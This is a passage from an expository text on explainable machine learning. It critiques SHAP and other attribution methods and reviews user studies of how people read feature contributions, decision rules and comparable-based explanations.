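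Even when SHAP values are exact and honestly reported, they explain why the model gave this output instead of its average output, which is an unusual thing to ask. The average may not be a result that anyone receives. In the previous section's invented loan model, the average risk is 30%, but every applicant's risk is either 20% or 60%. Someone refused a loan is more likely to ask why they weren't approved.

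Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show that the answer can be far from what a reader would expect. Their model has two attributes, each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common.

| First attribute | Second attribute | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the case to be explained, both attributes are 1. The first attribute guarantees the output, so changing the second makes no difference. Yet SHAP gives 0 to the first and 0.25 to the second. The average output is 0.75. Learning the first attribute raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is learned first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned second, which averages to 0. Learning the second attribute adds 0.5 if it is learned first and nothing otherwise, which averages to 0.25. *The Inadequacy of Shapley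 Values for Explainability* (2023) had already proved that exact Shapley values can rank attributes wrongly in this way, so computing them more precisely does not fix the problem.

Létoffé and colleagues want to keep Shapley's rule but change what it divides among the attributes. Their corrected scores depend on which groups of attributes, held at their present values, are enough to guarantee the prediction. If each such group is worth 1 and every other group is worth 0, the first attribute in the example scores 1 and the second scores 0, which agrees with common sense about which attribute matters. But scores of this kind have no direction and no longer add up to an amount in dollars or percentage points, so they can't replace the contribution column in a factor table.

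These models are invented, as are most of Kumar and colleagues' examples. They show that the misreadings are possible, but not how common they are in practice.

### Explanations that disagree

If contributions had one clear meaning, different methods should at least produce similar ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports how 25 data scientists decide whether two explanations of the same prediction conflict. They typically check whether the five to ten most important attributes are the same in both explanations and have the same signs. Eighteen also compare the order carefully. The data scientists pay little attention to differences in the numbers, because they expect those to vary between methods.

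The order of the factors can change even when the method stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. According to the paper, if a lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest of the time. The main reason given in a refusal notice could then depend on chance.

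Caraker and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that no method can fully rank correlated, interchangeable attributes in a way that is both stable and accurate for every model. Training can produce equally good models that rely on two such attributes in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about some of them. A method can avoid this only by declaring a tie, which leaves some attributes unranked relative to each other. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

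One recommendation is to average each attribute's importance score over at least 25 models and report ties. This makes the result stable, but the average describes a collection of models, and only one of them was used to refuse a given applicant. The theorem applies to importance across a whole model, not to the contributions for a single case. It also doesn't show an error in SHAP's arithmetic, since the models really do differ.

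*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes the more drastic step of training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and two other methods with the measured effects of interventions inside a neural network. In one part of the study, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the interventions' effects. The study dealt with a network's internal features, not the columns of a table, but the same caution applies to any comparison between methods.

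Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement between the pure, partial and full effects to attributes whose effects depend on each other, as in a × b, and to attributes that are correlated in the data. To reduce it, they divide the cases into groups in which both causes are weaker, much as Bo and colleagues divide houses by size. In one example from Herbinger and colleagues, part of the model is 3 × x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is always either 1 or −1. The effect of x₁ on its own averages zero across all cases, but it is 3x₁ among cases with x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ among the others. Within each group, x₁ has a single factor, either 3 or −3, and the pure, partial and full effects agree.

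This was tried on a model of hourly bicycle rentals in which the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained as more rounds of splitting were allowed, using a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees.

| Rounds of splitting | Most groups possible | Left of disagreement from combined effects | Left of disagreement from correlation |
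|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 8 | 4% | 11% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few groups, which helps designers who want short explanations. With eight groups, readers would still have to learn eight sets of factors. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when effects change abruptly, because smooth changes may need many groups. For example, if a and b can take any value, no finite number of groups makes a × b exactly linear.

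Dividing the cases into groups also fixes only one kind of misreading. Once attributes no longer affect each other's influence, a contribution shows what would be lost without the attribute, compared with the group average, but not what more of the attribute would do. The model 2 − (x − 1)² has a single attribute, so every method gives the same contribution of +2, yet that number can still mislead readers about the effect of increasing x.

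### Saying which question the number answers

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that researchers should treat explanations as statistics, simple numbers that summarize something complicated. A statistic is useful only if people know which question it answers. People can misread even a well-defined statistic. For example, scientists often take a p-value for the probability that there is no real effect, although it is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme if there were no effect.

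Bordt and colleagues think many contributions are worse than p-values, which readers can misunderstand but which at least have an agreed meaning. They describe two ways in which a formula can get such a meaning. Several independent attempts to define an idea may turn out to be equivalent, as happened with definitions of what a computer can compute. Or people may agree on the properties that any definition must have and then prove that only one formula has them. Contributions don't get a meaning in the first way, because different methods give different answers. SHAP's supporters can argue that only SHAP has a particular set of properties, but Kumar and colleagues object that readers have no reason to want all of them.

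The practical advice is to report each number with the question it was computed to answer. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish contributions. It draws on choices that usually go unstated, such as what counts as an attribute being absent, what the case is being compared with, and which other cases count as nearby. An expert could use the answers to tell whether two explanations conflict about the model or only concern different questions.

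It is less clear that this would help someone with no training. An accurate label for a SHAP value would be something like "the average change in the expected output when this value becomes known, over all possible orders". Bordt and colleagues believe that interpreting SHAP requires training in data science, and that explanations will mainly help experts. They make an exception for the smallest change that would alter a decision, which they think anyone can interpret. (When Xuan and colleagues tested such an explanation on lay readers, only 53% judged correctly what it stated, so this may be optimistic.)

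A factor is easier to label. "Each extra grade changes the explainer's total by −$7,100" is exactly true, whatever the model does. This label makes clear that the number describes the explainer, though readers still want to know about the model.

### Models that need no explainer

The most direct reply is to use a linear model for the prediction itself, rather than to explain another model. Its factors then describe the model exactly. Adding one unit of an attribute changes the output by that attribute's factor, whatever the case's attribute values. Returning an attribute to its reference value removes exactly its contribution. There is no gap between explanation and model to display, and no separate program that could hide what the model does. An applicant with the full table can multiply and add to check that it produces the score the lender used. The table also meets the EU court's demand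 for the procedure "actually applied" more clearly than an approximation could.

The usual objection is that linear models predict less well, by an amount that depends on the data. The next table extends the earlier comparison to all three of Bo and colleagues' datasets, showing the random forest alongside their directly trained formulas.

| Prediction | One set of factors | Base and increments | Random forest |
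|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, average error | $145,100 | $139,800 | $132,500 |
| Fuel economy, average error | 3.25 mpg | 2.84 mpg | 2.65 mpg |
| Heart disease, correct | 69.9% | 70.6% | 85.4% |

For fuel economy, the increments recover about two thirds of the accuracy that a single linear formula loses. For heart disease they recover almost nothing, and few patients would accept 15 more wrong answers in every hundred to get a clearer table. For the New York apartment prices mentioned earlier, a linear formula was enough. A designer can check whether a linear formula is accurate enough by fitting both kinds of model before deciding whether an explainer is necessary.

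Generalized additive models, which have a curve for each attribute, offer a compromise. Bordt and colleagues say that a person can inspect such a model and see how a prediction would change if an attribute changed, or whether the model rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk. They can't tell from inspection whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use, because that also depends on who applies and how their attributes are distributed. Checking for discrimination therefore requires a separate measure of fairness. The same is true of a linear model, even though every number in it is visible.

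An exact table can also mislead people about the world. A factor of $17,000 per bathroom means that the model's estimate rises by $17,000 for each additional bathroom if the other attributes stay fixed. A homeowner who installs a bathroom may not get $17,000 more for the house. Caraker and colleagues show that Lasso, which produces linear models with few factors, can put all the weight on one of two correlated attributes and none on the other, and that training again can reverse the choice. Readers could therefore be wrong to conclude that an attribute missing from the table has nothing to do with the outcome, even if they understand the model correctly.

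## How readers turn contributions into a guess at the model's answer

The misreadings in the previous section matter only if people use the contributions. Someone could instead remember that the model labeled an earlier high-alcohol wine "Type 2" and give the same answer for another high-alcohol wine. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues investigated whether people use the contributions or rely on memories of earlier cases. Researchers had often found that explanations didn't help, and had blamed confusion or poor memory without testing either.

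People in this study saw five attributes with their values, but no factors. Most also saw an unnumbered bar for each attribute's contribution. One version showed signed contributions, in blue if they favored Type 2 and in red if they favored Type 1. The other showed importance scores, which keep only the contributions that support the model's prediction. Here are both versions for an invented wine, with the bar lengths given as numbers.

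| Attribute | Value | Signed contribution | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 12% | 5 toward Type 2 | 5 |
| Vinegar taint | 0.38 g/L | 4 toward Type 1 | 0 |
| Sulphates | 0.58 g/L | 3 toward Type 2 | 3 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 10 mg/L | 1 toward Type 2 | 1 |
| pH | 3.1 | 1 toward Type 1 | 0 |

The bars toward Type 2 add up to 9 and the bars toward Type 1 add up to 5, so the model probably predicted Type 2. The importance scores show that alcohol supported the prediction most, but they don't show which type the model predicted.

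### How 20 students reasoned

Bin Rawshan and colleagues first listened to 20 undergraduates from various subjects think aloud. Each student went through two sessions of ten cases. For every case, they guessed the model's label from the values alone, guessed again with the explanation if there was one, and then saw the right answer. The neutral labels were meant to keep out associations with good or bad wine, although some students still talked about high and low quality. (The transcripts call the two types "Label 1" and "Label 2".)

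With signed contributions, all the students chose the label with the greater total bar length on its side. They rarely needed to add carefully. One chose Label 1 "because Alcohol has a very large red bar", and most looked at the smaller bars only when the two sides were close. A rough comparison is most likely to go wrong in those close cases. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* similarly found that people who had studied SHAP charts understood new cases less well when the model's prediction was close to the decision boundary. The study reports this effect for SHAP but not for LIME.

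Students used three strategies with importance scores. Some looked for the longest bars and tried to recall cases with similar values for those attributes. One student said that alcohol and sulphates mattered most for the wine on the screen, and chose Label 2 because "I remember similar values". The attributes these students compared therefore changed from case to case.

Others tried to add up the bars but had to remember which label each one supported. One believed that "low Sulphates is Label 1 and high Sulphates is Label 2", yet chose Label 1 for a wine with high sulphates because the other bars seemed to outweigh that one. This was reasonable, but the student misread the display, because an importance bar never counts against the model's prediction. A student who was sure which label one visible bar supported could have chosen that label without considering the other bars. The tutorial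 for the later online experiment described the bars only as "the level of importance" of each value, which gave people no hint that they worked this way.

A few students treated the scores as if they were attribute values. One decided that a wine was Type 1 "if Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol", regardless of how much of either it contained.

Students who had no explanation chose a few attributes and kept using them. One focused on vinegar taint and said, "I'm ignoring the rest." The same student later tried importance scores, but stopped trusting them because "sometimes it was wrong anyway".

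### A simulated reader

To find out how common these strategies are, the researchers turned each one into a small program and checked which program best reproduced the answers of a larger group. They call the set of programs CoAX. Most of them rely on a memory of past cases, an idea from the psychological theory of instance-based learning.

The program stores each case it sees, along with the model's label. When a new case arrives, it gives every stored case a weight:

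weight = e^(−α × distance) / √time

Distance is how much the two cases' attribute values differ, and time is how long ago the program stored the old case. The constant α varies between simulated people, and a high α means only close matches count. The program ignores any case whose memory has faded below a threshold. Its chance of answering "Type 2" is the remembered Type 2 cases' share of the total weight.

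Suppose α is 10 and the program has two wines in memory: a Type 1 wine from one step ago, at a distance of 0.2, and a Type 2 wine from four steps ago, at a distance of 0.1. Their weights are e⁻²/√1 = 0.135 and e⁻¹/√4 = 0.184. The program outputs "Type 2" with a probability of 58%, because the Type 2 wine is a closer match, even though it is from an earlier step.

The matching strategies differ in what they compare. The program imitates people who stick to a few attributes by using only those that have best separated the two labels so far. It imitates people who look for the longest bars by comparing the attributes with the highest importance scores, and it imitates the mistaken strategy by using importance scores in place of attribute values.

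The adding strategy works like a vote. Each attribute votes +1 for Type 2 or −1 for Type 1, and its importance score determines how much the vote counts:

chance of Type 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ × total))

The total is the sum of score × vote, and ζ is how decisively the person acts on it. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with votes of +1, −1 and +1 give a total of 0.3. If ζ is 2.8, about the average among the fitted programs, the chance of answering "Type 2" is 70%. With importance scores, the program infers each vote from remembered cases with similar values. Signed contributions already include the votes, so the program doesn't need remembered cases.

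The programs receive the bars as exact numbers, whereas people judge their lengths by eye. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) treats perceiving a display as a separate step before comprehending and interpreting it. CoAX leaves that step out, so it can't distinguish someone who misjudges a bar from someone who reasons badly about it.

### What 335 people did

The online experiment had 335 participants, after another 165 failed a screening test. For signed contributions, one screening question asked which two attributes favored Type 2, so everyone in that group had shown they could read a bar's direction. The six lay readers in *Why model why?*, who found that LIME's numbers didn't seem to add up, had no such preparation.

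Each participant worked with one of three models, which predicted wine quality, a person's income bracket or the type of forest on a piece of land. They practiced on ten cases with feedback. They then predicted the model's label for 18 cases with the display and 18 without it, and received no feedback. A second session repeated the whole procedure. The table shows how often their predictions matched the model's.

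| Explanation | During the test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions | Shown | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Signed contributions | Hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores | Shown | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance scores | Hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

For forests and wine, people did far better when they saw signed contributions than in any other condition. For income, the difference between signed contributions and importance scores could be due to chance. People may already have had ideas about how education or marriage relates to income, which would have helped them guess the directions that importance scores leave out.

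The evidence that people kept what they had learned is weaker than Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest. They write that, with the display hidden, people trained on either kind of explanation did significantly better than people who had never had one. Their tables support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for importance scores and wine. The trained groups scored higher in five of the six, so there may be a real benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. The researchers assigned only about one person in seven to the group without explanations, or roughly 16 people for each model.

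The next table shows which strategies best fitted people's answers, with ranges across the three models. It excludes the 14.2% of participants for whom coin tossing was the best fit.

| Display during the test | Adding | A fixed few attributes | Attributes with the longest bars | Scores as values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions | 100% | | | |
| Signed contributions, now hidden | 32–65% | 35–68% | | |
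| Importance scores | 37–39% | 22–35% | 18–37% | 3–7% |

The software inferred each person's strategy by choosing the program that best matched their 18 answers. The paper doesn't list the programs the software tried for each display, so the 100% may partly reflect a lack of alternatives.

After the signed contributions disappeared, between a third and two thirds of people stopped adding them up and went back to comparing a few attribute values, as if they had never seen an explanation. They had used the contributions without learning enough about them to reconstruct them later. Between 22% and 35% of people shown importance scores seem to have ignored them even while they were on the screen.

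Among people who could see importance scores, those who added the contributions did significantly better than those who relied on a fixed few attributes, for all three models. But the sum of the contributions approximates the model's output, so anyone who gives many right answers will tend to look like an adder, whatever method they used. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching people to add would help them.

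### How well the programs match individual people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning programs: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor program that copies the labels of the most similar cases, and a small neural network. The programs learned from the same ten practice cases as the participants, and the researchers adjusted each program's settings to match each participant's answers.

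One measure of fit is the probability that a program gave to the answers a person actually chose. Its average negative logarithm is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), and lower is better. A program with more adjustable settings can match random quirks in someone's answers, so the team also reports the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which charges for every setting:

BIC = 2 × n × NLL + p × ln n

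Here n is the number of answers, 18 in each test, and p is the number of settings. A lower BIC is again better. In the table, the percentage is the typical probability of a person's answer, calculated from the NLL, and the second number is the BIC.

| Program | No explanation | Importance scores | Signed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 54%, 27.7 | 55%, 27.4 | 56%, 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbors | 56%, 26.7 | 55%, 27.0 | 63%, 22.3 |
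| Neural network | 54%, 27.7 | 55%, 27.4 | 65%, 21.3 |
| CoAX | 63%, 26.0 | 68%, 25.8 | 73%, 25.7 |

CoAX has the highest probability in every column. It also has the lowest BIC in the first two, but only by about one point. With signed contributions, the neural network and the nearest-neighbor program both have clearly lower BICs, but the paper mistakenly prints CoAX's BIC in that column in bold as the best.

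The printed figures imply that the BIC penalty in that column was based on about five settings for CoAX and two for each of the other programs. CoAX's better match lowers its BIC by 4.3 compared with the neural network's, but its three extra settings raise it by 8.7.

People may still have been adding. The neural network also received the signed contributions and may have learned its own way of adding them. All three standard programs got fewer cases right than people did with signed contributions, which suggests that people had a method the programs hadn't fully learned from ten cases. But the BIC does undermine the claim that CoAX best explains how individuals answered with this display.

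The paper also reports a correlation of 0.988 between the scores of simulated and real groups. But the simulation copied the real people's mix of strategies and used settings fitted to their answers, so much of this agreement was built in.

### Experiments on simulated people

The team then simulated 100 people in each condition to run experiments that would be expensive with real participants. They varied the number of practice cases from one to thirteen, the number of attributes from one to nine, and the method for calculating the contributions.

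Practice helped up to a point when the display was hidden, but made no difference when people could see signed contributions. More attributes made the task harder with the display hidden, whereas people who saw signed contributions did better with more attributes. Signed contributions worked better than importance scores with all four methods tested, including SHAP and LIME.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test on real people. Some of the results follow directly from how they built the programs. For example, practice can't help a program that adds the bars without using its memory. The simulated people also kept the mix of strategies that real people had used with five attributes, although someone with nine attributes to add might well give up and look for a shortcut.

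### When the explanation gives away the answer

People who could see the signed contributions correctly predicted 94.7% of the forest model's labels. When the contributions were hidden, the same people got 56.6% right, slightly less than people who had never seen an explanation. They seem to have learned almost nothing about how the model classifies forests, which is a problem for the whole experiment.

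When there are only two labels, the side with the greater total bar length is nearly always the model's answer, so readers can guess it by comparing the two sides. The forest explanations came from SHAP, whose contributions add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The explanations for the other two models came from LIME, which only approximates the output, and this may be one reason people scored lower on them. A high score with the display shows that people can compare red with blue, but not necessarily that they understand anything about wine, forests or the model.

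Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had raised this objection in 2020, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They called it a "trivial task" to predict a model's output from an explanation that reveals it. In their own forward simulation test, people studied 16 cases with the model's labels and then predicted its output for new ones. The same people then studied the 16 cases again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the new cases without seeing any explanations. The model had got half the test cases wrong, so people couldn't do well just by knowing the true answers.

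The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Of the five kinds of explanation, only LIME clearly helped with tabular data, and none clearly helped with text. LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, give or take 9, from an average of 71%. Its display was close to a factor table, with weights, a constant and a total. This gain combines the forward test with a second test, in which people saw the explanation of a case and predicted the output for an altered version. On the second test, with tables and text combined, only explanations that pointed to a similar known case clearly helped, raising accuracy by 9.5 points. When Hase and Bansal looked at the forward test alone, again combining tables with text, LIME's gain was 5.7 points and could have been due to chance. Some students said they found it hard to remember what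 they had learned.

Their tabular data came from the same income dataset that Bin Rawshan and colleagues used, also with LIME. On that data, people who had trained with signed contributions scored 11 points higher with the display hidden than people who had never seen an explanation. The models and procedures differed, and the later result was not statistically significant, but the two results together make it more plausible that people can learn something lasting from contributions when the subject is familiar.

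Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating Explanations* that an explanation can reveal a model's output without helping people understand the model. For example, it could highlight the first word of a text whenever the output is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1. People who noticed this pattern and could see the explanations during a test would predict every output correctly while knowing nothing about the model. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend removing explanations before the test.

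Even an exact linear explanation may not pass this stricter test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a model that labels hotel reviews genuine or fake by adding up a weight for each word. During training, some participants saw the words highlighted according to their weights. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants had little time to forget. Participants also tried to edit each review so that the model would change its label.

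| | With highlights in training | Never any highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label guessed correctly, test | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Label changed by editing, training | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| Label changed by editing, test | 16.0% | 15.0% |

While visible, the highlights made people more than four times as likely to change the label, but almost all of that advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed. A small benefit remained in the test, where people who had trained with highlights reduced the model's confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may remember a few useful words without knowing how all the words combine. A table of five attributes should be easier to remember because it has far fewer rows than a review has words.

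Hiding the labels' meaning, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did by calling them Type 1 and Type 2, doesn't prevent leakage. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers and replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". They then added a deliberately empty explanation that only linked Class_0 with "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real concept-based method. They recommend a baseline like this whenever a test uses anonymous labels. The equivalent in the wine experiment would be a display showing only "Type 2", which would probably beat the signed contributions.

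Importance scores don't identify the label, but they can make it look more certain than it is. For the invented wine at the start of this section, the signed bars total 9 on one side and 5 on the other, while the importance scores show only the 9. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this can happen when a method selects the attributes that best support one class. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to the hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies" from a note that the patient "denies chest pain".

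Leakage, where an explanation reveals the answer, is not necessarily a fault. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimate that explanations written by people reveal the answer about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another. This does no harm to an applicant who has been refused a loan, because they already know the outcome. In an experiment, however, leakage prevents researchers from telling whether readers understood the model or just read the answer off the explanation.

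They sort the cases by whether the explanation alone is enough to predict the output. Within each group, they measure how much the explanation improves on predictions from the case alone, then average the two results. Suppose explanations give away the answer in 90 of 100 cases and improve accuracy by 40 points there, but make no difference in the other 10. The ordinary average gain is 36 points, while the adjusted gain is 20. With signed contributions and two labels, the group where the explanation doesn't give away the answer might be too small to measure.

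Another solution is to design an explanation that can't reveal the answer. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with line graphs, the highlight showed where the deciding feature was, but people had to look at the graph to see whether it was a peak or a valley. Even with fully correct highlights, many people stayed close to chance while others did very well.

An experimenter could show one group a table's signed bars with the attribute names and values covered. If that group predicted the labels as well as people who saw the whole table, the scores would reflect only a comparison of bar lengths. A designer can also leave out the contributions and show only the factors, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did in *Rules or Weights?*. People then have to combine the factors with the case's values to answer.

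## Whether factors serve readers better than rules, adjusted examples or text

Someone who sees factors without contributions has to multiply and add to reach an answer. A decision tree doesn't require this arithmetic. It is a flowchart in which each question compares one attribute with a cut-off, and the answers lead to a label. One student traced a wine to the label Type 2 by noting that its alcohol was 13%, above the cut-off of 11; its vinegar taint was below 0.56; and its sulphates were 0.77, above 0.5.

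Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared rules with factors in *Rules or Weights?* because earlier comparisons had disagreed. In one, rules made people more precise and saved them effort. *Evaluating Explainable AI* favored LIME over rules, and a large study found decision trees easier to follow than logistic regression. The new comparison used two neural networks, one classifying wines as high or low quality and the other classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants again saw the classes labeled only "Type 1" and "Type 2". Both kinds of explanation were global.

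### Two ways to use a factor table

Twenty-four undergraduates first thought aloud while using both formats. With factors, some roughly multiplied each value by its factor, ignored the small results, and judged only whether the total was positive (Type 2) or negative (Type 1). This became difficult when the total was near zero, where one student said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". When the table disappeared, some tried to do the same from memory. One was confident of remembering every factor, while another remembered only that the factor for bruises on a mushroom was minus 500.

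Other students skipped the numbers and remembered only the sign and strength of each attribute. They looked at the bar beside each value to see whether it was high or low, and recalled which type that suggested. For example, low vinegar taint, low pH and high alcohol meant Type 2. Feedback helped them refine their estimates of each attribute's strength. After a mistake, one student decided that sulphates must matter more than they had thought.

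Students who had to recall a decision tree tried to retrace it from the top, and one wrong cut-off could lead them down the wrong branch. One student used 0.56 instead of 0.72. This kind of mistake is easy to make because a tree can test the same attribute twice with different cut-offs.

### Working backwards to change the outcome

The students also had to change one attribute, as little as possible, so that the model would give the other label. When they could see the factor table, some worked out the answer by division. One had a total of 290 and a factor of 90 for a mushroom's height. Dividing 290 by 90 gives about 3.2, so the student lowered the height by 4. Sometimes no realistic change was large enough. Another student set alcohol to its minimum, but its factor was too small to change the sign of the total.

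Nobody could do this division without the table. Students who remembered signs and strengths adjusted an attribute with a large effect until they thought the label would change. Those with a tree moved an attribute across a cut-off, usually the one at the top or the last one before the label. Some repeated a change they had made earlier, which was quick but ignored the new case.

### Accuracy against time

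Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into CoXAM, a simulated reader that chooses among them. Its memory fades, as it does in their earlier program CoAX. CoXAM stores each factor as one item in memory but needs several items for each question in a tree (the attribute, the cut-off and where each answer leads), so a tree has more parts to forget.

When the program uses factors, it measures how clearly the contributions point to one label:

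evidence = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their sizes

Contributions of +300, −200 and +100 add up to 200, and their sizes add up to 600, so the evidence is 200/600, or 0.33. If all three had the same sign, the evidence would be 1. With weaker evidence, the program takes longer and its answer is closer to a guess. The program also spends one second on each number it reads and two on each mental calculation.

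The program then values each strategy by

value = chance of a right answer − γ × seconds taken

where γ is how much accuracy the simulated person would give up to save a second. In the simulation for wine, with the explanation in view, remembering signs and strengths is right 75.5% of the time and takes 11.2 seconds. Following the tree is right 72.1% of the time and takes 8.7 seconds. The extra 3.4 percentage points therefore cost 2.5 seconds. Anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 points to save a second should prefer the tree, and simulated readers who had learned both formats mostly did.

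### What 340 people did

The main experiment had 340 online participants, after a comprehension check excluded 300 others. One group saw factors, one saw trees, and a third saw one or the other at random. All participants predicted the model's label for 40 cases, with feedback after each, and then tried to change the label in 40 more cases without feedback. The explanation was visible for only some of the predictions and half of the attempts to change the label. Each format had a short and a long version, with three or six factors and trees two or three questions deep, but length made no significant difference.

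The researchers chose cases so that each explanation agreed with the model 90% of the time. Someone who applied either format perfectly would therefore score 90% on the predictions, and someone who guessed would score 50%. This tests fairly how well people read each format, but it removes a difference that matters in practice, because one format may be much more faithful to a given model than the other.

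These are the differences between the formats that met the study's strict threshold for significance:

| Task | Factors | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label, wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Predict the label, mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Change the label, wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither format was better in every case. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees did better on the mushroom data because those data are less linear and that tree had two fewer endpoints.

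People with trees did much better when they could see them. They correctly predicted 74.8% of the wine labels and 78.7% of the mushroom labels with the tree in view, but only 63.9% of each from memory. People with factors showed no significant difference between seeing the factors and working from memory. The researchers conclude that factors are easier to absorb, but the same result would appear if the table of factors had helped little even when people could see it.

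For wine, the evidence favors absorption. When no explanation was shown, people who had learned factors scored 8.4 points higher than people who had learned a tree, although both groups got the same kind of feedback. Part of this lead may have come from the instructions. The factors tutorial, unlike the tree tutorial, suggested a shortcut, for example that high vinegar taint usually means Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high.

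The table probably added little for mushrooms. People who could see the factors scored 65.6%, barely more than the 63.9% scored by people relying on a partly remembered decision tree. They would have scored 90% if they had done the arithmetic correctly. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much people learned from the feedback alone.

### What the simulation adds

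The accuracy of each strategy comes from the simulation, because nobody could observe which strategy a participant used on a given case.

| Simulated strategy | Wine, visible | Wine, hidden | Mushrooms, visible | Mushrooms, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough multiplication | 48.6% | 49.1% | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| Signs and strengths | 75.5% | 73.5% | 49.4% | 56.1% |
| Following the tree | 72.1% | 65.5% | 74.6% | 63.2% |

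According to the simulation, people should multiply for mushrooms but rely on signs and strengths for wine. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder. Even so, it is surprising that multiplying with the table in view does no better than guessing for wine. That estimate is imprecise because the program seldom selected this strategy.

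The simulation is more useful for explaining why people shown trees so rarely managed to change a wine's label. The next table separates edits that would change the explanation's label from edits that would change the model's, again for simulated readers who can see the explanation.

| Simulated strategy for wine | Changes the explanation's label | Changes the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by a factor | 57.0% | 47.3% |
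| Signs and strengths | 55.8% | 50.3% |
| Crossing a cut-off in the tree | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Repeating an earlier change | 31.4% | 20.9% |

Judged by the explanation's own prediction, crossing a cut-off works slightly better than either way of using factors. But the model often keeps its label when the tree's label changes. The instruction to change as little as possible makes this worse, because it leaves a case just past the cut-off, where the tree and the model are most likely to disagree. Their 90% agreement was for the original cases, not the edited ones. The low score of 26.8% may therefore be due more to where this tree put its cut-offs than to how well people read it. For the same reason, an applicant who raised one figure just past a published cut-off could be refused again.

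All these simulated figures need caution, because the program, CoXAM, predicts individuals poorly. The fit statistics imply that it typically assigned a probability of 61% for wine and 58% for mushrooms to the answers factor readers actually gave, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the BIC, which penalizes adjustable settings and where lower is better, CoXAM scores 54.1 for mushrooms with factors, while random guessing would score 55.5. The program's group averages were within about two points of the real ones, but the researchers had fitted its settings to the same people.

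### Starting from a known case

Factors and rules both build an answer from scratch, whereas real-estate appraisers usually start from the sale price of a similar house, called a comparable, and adjust it for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), from the same Singapore research group, turns this practice into a way of explaining a model.

The simplest correction, called "linear adjustment", uses factors. Suppose a comparable sold for $500,000, and the house being valued has 500 more square feet but is three miles farther from downtown. At $20,000 per thousand square feet and −$5,000 per mile, the corrections are +$10,000 and −$15,000, so the estimate is $495,000. (The paper prints $505,000, apparently a sign error.) In the experiments, the factors came from LIME, fitted around the comparable. These factors can be wrong for a house that differs a lot from the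 comparable.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose "trace adjustment", which moves from the comparable to the house in question in small steps. The method is designed to follow the model's predictions for imaginary houses between the two. It favors steps that are similar in size, change few attributes, and don't change the same attribute twice. Here is the paper's example for a 910-square-foot house.

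| Step | Change | Adjustment | Price so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sale price of the comparable | | $600,000 |
| 1 | Living area from 1,180 to 910 sq ft | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| 2 | Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| 3 | Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

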